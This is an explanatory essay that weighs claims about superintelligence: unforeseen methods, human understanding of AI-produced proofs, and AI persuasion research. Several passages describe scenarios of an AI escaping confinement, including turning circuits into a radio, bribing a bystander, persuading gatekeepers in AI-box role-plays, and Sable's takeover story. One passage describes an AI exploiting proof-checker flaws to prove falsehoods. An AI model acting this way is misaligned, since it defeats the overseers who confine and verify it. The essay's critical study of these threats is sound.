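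In very simple settings, superior intelligence makes no difference. A person who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can always force a draw, even against a perfect player. But Yudkowsky points out that every game takes place within a much more complicated world, so a machine might have options that no analysis of tic-tac-toe could reveal. For example, it might turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

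An agent can also be unpredictable without being especially intelligent. A program that searches among solutions people find hard to imagine may surprise them even if it is less capable than they are overall, so a surprising move is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

The strong form of uncontainability involves facts that people don't know. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because people then didn't know how a fluid's temperature changes when it is compressed and allowed to expand.

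This is a case of unknown laws, but probably not of lasting bafflement, because the householder would feel the cold air once the machine was running, and a good teacher could explain the rest. A larger gap in the example is that it shows what a long lead in knowledge can do, rather than what greater intelligence can do. People today can build air conditioners because they inherited nine centuries of discoveries, and there is no reason to think they are much more intelligent than people were in the eleventh century. Applying the example to a superintelligence therefore also requires assuming that greater intelligence would quickly produce such a lead.

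### Bostrom's superpowers and the 2025 book

Bostrom tried to be more specific about what a superintelligence could do. In *Superintelligence*, he listed six "cognitive superpowers", each of which is an extreme ability at a task that could bring power:

| Superpower | What the system would excel at |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents |
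| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems |
| Technology research | Designing and developing new technologies |
| Economic productivity | Doing work that earns money |

People already do all six, so the list itself describes only extreme skill. Bostrom expected more than that. He warned readers not to picture a superintelligence as a scientific genius among ordinary people, because the gap might be more like the one between an ordinary person and a beetle. He also argued that a superintelligence would not choose a plan so stupid that people today could see how it was bound to fail, which extends the chess argument to the whole world.

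Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the extracts quoted in *Book Review*, an online review, they divide intelligence into two abilities, predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem that leaves substantial room to improve on human performance, which excludes tic-tac-toe. They predict human extinction as the endpoint, but write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints".

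The book does not assume that a superintelligence could break the laws of nature. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter on a conflict between people and a superintelligence answers the objection that even a superintelligence must obey physics. *Book Review* describes a kind of quiz in the book about what a superintelligence could do, with examples of things nature already does. Grass copies itself, and trees build themselves largely out of air. Physics must allow such feats, but this doesn't show that anyone could soon engineer them, and the case for nanotechnology has the same gap.

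*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable, which tries many tactics at once, and the outcome doesn't depend on which of them works. One reviewer, who mostly agrees with the book, picks out three steps that a reader might dispute: all of Sable's copies must work together, Sable must get well ahead of every other AI, and people must fail to notice and respond in time. A reader could accept that Sable would find methods nobody had foreseen and still doubt each of these steps.

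### People who already seem magical

Perhaps people are simply easy to amaze. The pseudonymous writer Expertium argues this in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. Expertium accepts that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, but gives five examples of people who have done things that most of us would have thought impossible. Readers offered less magical explanations for them:

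| Person | Feat | Readers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken | Recognised Indonesia from a patch of blue sky and Jordan from its pavement | Long practice, and a video that shows only his best guesses |
| Stephen Wiltshire, an artist | Drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows | An exceptional memory, which any computer has |
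| Magnus Carlsen, a chess champion | Played ten opponents while blindfolded | Strong players already picture the board in their heads |
| Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a drug trafficker | Ran a drug empire from prison | Cash for bribes, and a brother outside who ran the business |
| Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator | Talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone | Surrender was probably their best option anyway |

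Expertium replied that persuading people and handling a network of enemies are also forms of intelligence. Unlike Guzmán, a confined AI would have no cash for bribes, but Expertium doubted that this would matter much. Another reader suggested the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev as a better example. Nechayev won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside.

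None of these skills would give a person much power on its own. As one reader pointed out, anybody can match Wiltshire with a camera and Carlsen with a chess program. Nobody thinks it magical that a chess program plays without looking at a board, so people are amazed partly because a human brain can do it. Another reader said that AI systems built for Rainbolt's guessing game had been far better than him for years.

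A reader made a stronger argument by imagining one system with all these skills at once, running as many copies of itself as it could. Someone objected that this assumes most of the conclusion, because the five examples come from five different people, each of whom excels in a narrow field. Expertium answered that language models already have expert knowledge in many fields, so an AI with several extreme skills is a fairly small step from current models.

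The post makes a good case that extreme skill can look like magic. It is much weaker evidence that general intelligence produces such skill, since practice, money and connections explain a lot of what these five people did. It has little bearing on the other kinds of magic, because none of the five used a law of nature that nobody else knew. Experiments are better evidence about persuasion than one negotiator's phone call.

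### Could anything prove the claim wrong?

Critics complain that believers can credit a superintelligence with whatever ability their argument needs. If someone shows why one plan would fail, Bostrom's reasoning implies that the system would have chosen another. *The Futility of Intelligence*, published on LessWrong, objects that people now use the word "intelligence" as they once used "magic", as an easy explanation for anything.

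Some arguments deserve this criticism. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever allows its owner to choose what happens, even against active opposition. It concludes that building something more intelligent than people means giving up control to it, and that the argument needs no further steps. The conclusion follows from the definition, but under that definition nobody could know that a machine was more intelligent than people until it had faced their opposition and won. A machine that designed better chips than any engineer, for example, might still lose.

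The chess argument can be tested because it specifies the game, the goal and the opponent, and any game that Kasparov fails to win counts against it. The claim that a superintelligence "will find a way" is compatible with any outcome. To be testable, it would have to state what the system will achieve, with what resources and by when, but it wouldn't have to describe the means.

Yudkowsky has made at least one fairly specific claim. He said a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. According to *Book Review*, many people called this crazy, and then the AI company DeepMind solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence. Other claims of his are far bolder, and a reader of Understanding AI calls one of them, about deducing general relativity from a falling apple, an overstatement. One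 success doesn't vindicate the rest, but it shows that people who make such claims can make them testable.

### Prophets and machine gods

Other critics see the whole way of thinking as religious or magical. In *In Algorithms We Trust* (2020), Nathan Schradle argues that popular scientific thinking about AI and quantum computing is a modern version of what scholars of religion call magical thinking. He uses the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's definition of magic as treating certain human actions as if they were part of the machinery of nature. Schradle finds this in Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes that computers will let people remake their minds and eventually the universe.

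He also points out that people already rely on AI systems that nobody fully understands. Deep Patient, a program developed at a New York hospital, identified illnesses from liver cancer to schizophrenia better than earlier methods did, although nobody was certain which patterns it had found in the patients' records. Schradle wants to challenge the belief that modern science ever made a clean break with magic, not to show that forecasts about AI are false. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) similarly argues that Western society is still bound up with religious and magical thought, despite denying it. An article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens goes further and describes AI as driven by magical thinking.

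In his December 2025 Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes a more political charge. He says the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and he calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". In his view, talk of machine gods helps companies attract money and avoid regulation, and it distracts the public from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers. He compares the theoretical writing of Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theology, brilliant and intricate but disconnected from how engineers developed AI. He concedes that it clarified questions about control and long-term risk. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay is also suspicious of the excitement about human-level AI, which he compares to religious teaching about the end of the world.

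Their suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive with shares to sell predicts a miracle. It applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the development of more powerful AI. A forecast can also sound religious and still come true. Roger Bacon predicted flying machines, and ships that would go faster with one man steering than with a full crew driving them. Clarke thought these predictions were more an act of faith than of logic when Bacon made them, but they all came true.

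The religious comparison is most damaging when someone argues that a superintelligence could do anything because nobody can foresee what it would do. That would make it all-powerful, like a god who works in mysterious ways. The chess argument doesn't support this conclusion, since an unpredictable player still has to make legal moves.

### Rockets, stars and uranium

Unforeseen methods are normal in the history of technology. Clarke sorted experts' failed predictions into two kinds. In one, which he called a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but doesn't see where they lead.

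His best example, which Arsov also reproduces, is a 1926 calculation by Professor A. W. Bickerton. A gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, Bickerton calculated, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. He concluded that a shot at the Moon was basically impossible. Bickerton's figure for the escape energy was about right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn hundreds of tons of it close to the Earth and send only a small load onwards. In 1959, a Soviet rocket carried half a ton to the Moon in this way, using only physics that was available to Bickerton.

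A failure of imagination happens when nobody has yet discovered the vital facts. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte said people could never know what the stars were made of. Scientists later found out with the spectroscope, an instrument that spreads starlight into its colours. Clarke also imagines telling a scientist in about 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have called this "magic, not science", with good reason, because no chemical reaction between them could supply a millionth of that energy.

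Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of evidence. According to Lawfare's summary of their book, they argue that aircraft, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable even though physics permitted them, and they see no reason superintelligence should be different.

Clarke chose cases in which the doubters were wrong, but physicists have been right to reject perpetual-motion machines for generations. So the record shows that people are bad at foreseeing how a goal could be achieved, but not that every goal is achievable. The discoveries in his examples also took many people decades. A superintelligence could leave observers equally far behind within a few years only if fast progress in AI brought fast progress in other sciences.

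The prediction of extreme skill clearly survives the objections, because chess programs already have it. The case for unforeseen means is nearly as strong. Anyone who accepts that a system could far outdo people at a complicated task should expect it to use methods people had not thought of, provided the task can be done at all. The appeal to unknown laws is more speculative. Physicists have been surprised before, but nobody knows how many useful laws remain undiscovered, and a superintelligence might achieve a great deal without them.

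The claim that a superintelligence would baffle people permanently has the weakest support. In all of Clarke's examples, people eventually understood what had once seemed like magic. Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, observes that even superhuman chess is still chess, and that people can follow most of what the program AlphaZero does. He leaves open whether the rest of the world is like chess in this respect, or whether a superintelligence could reach levels that people could not understand.

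## Could people understand what a superintelligence did?

A person can find two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first prime that works is the twenty-third, 83, and the other factor is 97. Someone given this answer can check it with one multiplication. But a person can do the search or the check without understanding why 8,051 has these factors. The reason is that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), which here is 83 × 97. A person who understands this can factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², without searching.

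Finding an answer, checking it and understanding it are different things, and finding often gets harder much faster than checking does. A computer can check two proposed factors of a six-hundred-digit number by multiplying them in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding those factors with the best published methods for ordinary computers could take far longer than a human lifetime. Some answers are also hard to check. Whether a chess move is the best one depends on what would follow every other move, and a plan to keep the peace for fifty years can't be fully tested until that time has passed.

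A superintelligence might produce results that people could check but not understand. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is permanently beyond human understanding.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that nothing is beyond human understanding. He starts with computers. An adding machine can only add, but a machine with a few more basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. Deutsch calls this change a jump to universality. Number systems made a similar jump. The Romans needed new symbols as their numbers grew, while ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number.

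Deutsch thinks human minds have made this jump with explanations. People guess at an explanation, criticise it and replace it with a better one, and he sees no subject on which this process has to stop. He therefore calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers of their own. On this view, Vinge's dog would never reach a human insight at any speed because dogs have not made the jump, but a machine could not surpass people in the same way because there is no further jump to make.

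Deutsch also argues that anyone who thinks part of the world is beyond all human explanation believes in the supernatural, because events there would look to us like the acts of gods.

Deutsch's comparison with computers does not prove his claim about minds, because being able to run any program doesn't guarantee being able to understand everything. A clerk with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program one step at a time without knowing what it was for. Deutsch's argument also depends on the claim that guessing and criticism can reach every explanation, and the main evidence for that is how well they have worked so far.

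The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, even though its own body contains electrons. McGinn suspects that people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. They can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain tissue by examining a brain, but neither method shows them both. He thinks this property is natural, so Deutsch's charge of believing in the supernatural does not apply to his view.

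Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, while people do understand the question McGinn says they can't answer. This weakens McGinn's example, but closure might also cover questions that would never occur to anyone. No person could give an example of those, and neither side can settle the matter by argument alone.

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand with unlimited time and memory, both are limited in practice. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four new items in mind at once. They can hold more by learning to treat a group of items as one, but the learning takes time. A person who reads ten pages a day would need more than 68 years to read an explanation of 250,000 pages. A team could divide up the pages, but then no member would understand the whole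 explanation.

Deutsch's best reply is that explanations get shorter as people improve them. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide this week whether to follow a machine's advice. The practical questions are how much people can shorten a machine's reasoning and how long that takes, and recent cases provide some evidence about both.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

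AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could have learned ideas that people didn't already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to strong players.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The team took positions in which the program preferred one line of play to another, and searched for a combination of those numbers that was consistently higher along the preferred line. Each combination was a candidate concept. They discarded a concept if patterns from human games could express it as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other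 positions of the same kind.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, with no verbal explanation of the concepts. All four did better on a new set of positions illustrating the same concepts. The concepts tended to combine familiar principles in unfamiliar ways, often with less weight on keeping pieces than a human player would give. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack but could understand.

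The experiment had only four players, and some of their gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The team also kept only the concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. It does show that a program can develop ideas without human help and that people can learn some of them from examples.

### A counterexample anyone can check

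On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* took its title from his casual announcement.

The conjecture is about maps that send each point (x, y, z), where x, y and z can be complex numbers, to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. In the counterexample, the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The formula for the third coordinate, for example, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which gives 0 at the first point, 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5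 = 0 at the third.

To confirm that the map keeps nearby points apart, one also has to calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog. He wrote that the bare formula looks like a massive miracle. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, but the map's three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each to choose. A blind search would have been very unlikely to find it.

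Other people had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms. It begins with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. For example, the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is (t − 1) times a quadratic, but also (t − 2) times a different quadratic and (t − 3) times a third. So three different pairs give the same product, just as the counterexample sends three points to the same place. But a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from the linear factor. Two pairs that are close together therefore never give the same product.

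The remaining step is to show that a suitable collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this with about a page of algebra, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. So even when an example is short and fully checked, people can understand most of it and still lack a satisfying explanation for one step. Other explanations are less complete. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

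### An answer without a solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can. The company released a manuscript and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

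Four days later, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that OpenAI had supplied an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps, which a machine can check without understanding any of them. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, teach and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first seeing why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

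On 3 September, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and would gain little from a yes-or-no answer to the problem. The problem matters mostly because work on it leads to further mathematics, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose.

Another result shows what a human explanation adds. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs of blow-up for several related fluid equations, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The proofs relied heavily on AI, but Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone, and Tao summarised them in a paragraph. The method starts with a flow and adds small, rapid ripples in one place. The slower motion amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate and amplify a still finer set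 in the same way. The ripples hardly disturb the slower motion. A mathematician who knows this can ask whether the same thing would happen in another equation, which is not easy to do from a list of valid steps.

Mathematicians value the machine check as well. According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back one further result because Lean had not finished verifying it. But checking the Lean version of a proof does not check the accompanying manuscript. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. The theorem is still proved, but people who read the manuscript are not reading the argument that the computer checked.

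On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, and together with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the related Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof came first because people could read it. The Navier–Stokes paper came next. It still needed proper writing, but it had a clear strategy of building an approximate solution by computer and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. A proof that existed only as computer code came last.

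### Seventeen million lines

That proof was of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how evenly the prime numbers spread out. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the estimate and the true count never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000.

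Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, which he had produced with Claude. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). A written version existed, but it was more than 250,000 pages long.

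Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on 21 November that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these programs took less than 28 minutes. People only had to make sure that the few lines stating the theorem meant what they should, without reading all 17 million lines.

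On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same result without AI. Torres reports that one expert had been reading the draft for months, and that people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

Mathematicians have begun to understand the machine's proof, though this has taken longer than checking it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is that certain weighted counts of primes stay below a limit throughout long stretches of numbers. Mathematicians have known since Riemann that irregularities in the primes correspond to the zeros of a particular function, and a zero in the wrong place would conflict with that limit. A symmetry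 of the function then completes the proof. This outline is easy to follow, but nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate.

Rubinstein's guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. On 2 December, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gave a short derivation that omits the crucial arithmetic bound.

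Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But they were still some way from an explanation. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that distilling the proof's ideas will probably take years.

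The speed of the shortening supports Deutsch, because it shows that the length of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to how long the explanation has to be. A 250,000-page argument looked like more than a lifetime's reading, but within five days there was a version that a small team could hope to study. However, people are catching up partly because machines are helping them. Claude helped with the shortening, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems.

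### Beyond checkable mathematics

The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that AI can seem magical because it is extremely skilled. They also support the prediction that a superintelligence would use methods people did not foresee, since specialists had worked on the Jacobian conjecture for decades without trying the polynomial multiplication that refutes it. The proofs don't support the idea that it would use unknown laws of nature. The closest thing to a law of nature in mathematics is an axiom, and Rubinstein found that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

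These cases also do not show that people will be permanently baffled. The Jacobian counterexample made sense to specialists within a day or so, and the Riemann proof has been getting clearer for two weeks. The proof could still contain a part that nobody ever finds illuminating, but it is much too early to conclude that it does.

People might be able to understand every result in principle and still fail to keep up with them all. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and she criticises OpenAI for releasing 372 results in 719 files without doing so. If AI systems produced a hundred major results a year and mathematicians could digest fifty, the backlog of unexplained results would grow by fifty a year. McBurnett reports that Tao wants his profession to give less credit for being first to prove something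 and more for digesting proofs. That would help, but people would still digest proofs slowly compared with a system that kept getting faster.

Much stronger systems might also use ideas further from human ones. Claude and OpenAI's models learned from human mathematics, and the Riemann proof draws on decades of number theory that specialists already know. AlphaZero didn't learn from people, but chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules.

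People may still be able to check a superintelligence's proofs when they can no longer understand them, because a sound checker never accepts a false proof, however clever or dishonest its source. Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws in the proof assistant Lean to prove something false. AI models found a burst of such flaws in 2026, and in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he responded by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a flaw without being asked to.

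No such checker exists for most of what people would want from a superintelligence. A new drug needs trials, and an economic policy may take years to show its effects. People would have to rely more on the system's explanation, which might be clear and persuasive but wrong. One safeguard is to test whether people can use the explanation to solve a new problem without the machine's help, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters. This works only if someone can tell whether they solved it.

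## Could a superintelligence talk people into anything?

A persuasive but wrong explanation would be most dangerous if a superintelligence could get anyone to believe it. The strong claim about machine persuasion is that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything, while the weak claim is that it would be more persuasive on average than the best humans. The weak claim could be true even if the system failed to persuade most of the people it talked to, as even excellent salespeople often do.

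The claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything can't hold without conditions. If one superintelligence tried to persuade a juror that the defendant was guilty, and another tried to persuade the same juror that the defendant was innocent, at least one would fail. So the claim can be true only if the persuader has no equal opponent. It also needs a time limit, because a superintelligence might be able to persuade someone over twenty years of friendship but not in an hour's conversation.

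People were making such claims long before anyone could test them. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five text role-plays and persuaded the other player to let him out in three. Nobody published the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded those players or whether it would work on someone guarding a real machine. In 2023, Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. By then, language models could hold a long conversation, so researchers could start to measure how persuasive they were.

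### From conspiracy believers to debating champions

AI had an early success in weakening conspiracy beliefs, which psychologists considered especially stubborn. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their evidence with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterarguments tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fall of that size would take a believer from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which is still on the believing side. People with deeply entrenched beliefs moved less, and Costello told Axios that the method is "not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024). The AI could also rely on facts to make its case, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its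 claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether AI persuades better than people do. They had 900 participants debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and other basic details. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had none, and it was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the details, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with them, it had no statistically clear lead on topics about which people tend to hold strong opinions. The team first reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the details than without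 them, but withdrew that result in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error.

The human debaters in that experiment had no financial reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who did. In the main experiment, with 1,242 people, quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for steering them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it.

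Many of them would have chosen that answer anyway, so the error rates are more informative. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. The error rate rose to 38% when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 45% when Claude did. So Claude's false arguments led to about one extra wrong answer in every seven questions. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the human persuaders overall.

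Results from other comparisons were mixed as well, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then ran a much harder test, with 6,923 people on the receiving end. In three of their four experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political subject:

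| Persuader | Shift in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was larger than those debaters' lead over random members of the public. In the team's estimates of individual persuasiveness, no debater or member of the public exceeded the average for AI.

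So the weak claim is already true of systems well short of superintelligence in text conversations about policy. It may not be true everywhere, because the experiments did not cover face-to-face conversations, and experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters.

But these results also show that AI is far from satisfying the strong claim. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. More than half of those who talked to an AI still did not support the proposal, even though they only had to change an answer in a survey.

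In the fourth experiment, being persuaded did cost people money, though the stakes were very low. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, again far more than human persuaders managed. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years added about 7 pence.

How much an AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the two effects. Conversations from which people reported learning more changed their opinions more but did not make them more likely to act. Providing information about the issue was among the AI's most effective strategies for changing attitudes but its least effective for getting people to sign a petition.

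### Facts, true or false

AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. In the contest with experts, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude was persuasive because words such as "completely" and "totally" made it sound more certain, but such words did not account for AI's lead over the experts.

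In a larger 2025 study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues separately tested the factors that developers can control. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

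Training for persuasion helped too. The team trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. It made a small one of these models at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, so people with little money could build a highly persuasive model.

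Making models bigger helped less, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested single messages in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They asked 25,982 Americans for their views on political issues, most of whom had first read a message from one of 24 models. The best-fitting curve implied that a model a hundred times larger than the leading ones would add only 1.25 points. One possible reason is that bigger models had been more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject, which the best models already did almost every time.

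Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 study of conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage. These experiments gave the models fairly basic information, such as a person's age, politics and reasons for an opinion. A system that had read ten years of someone's private messages might tailor its messages more effectively.

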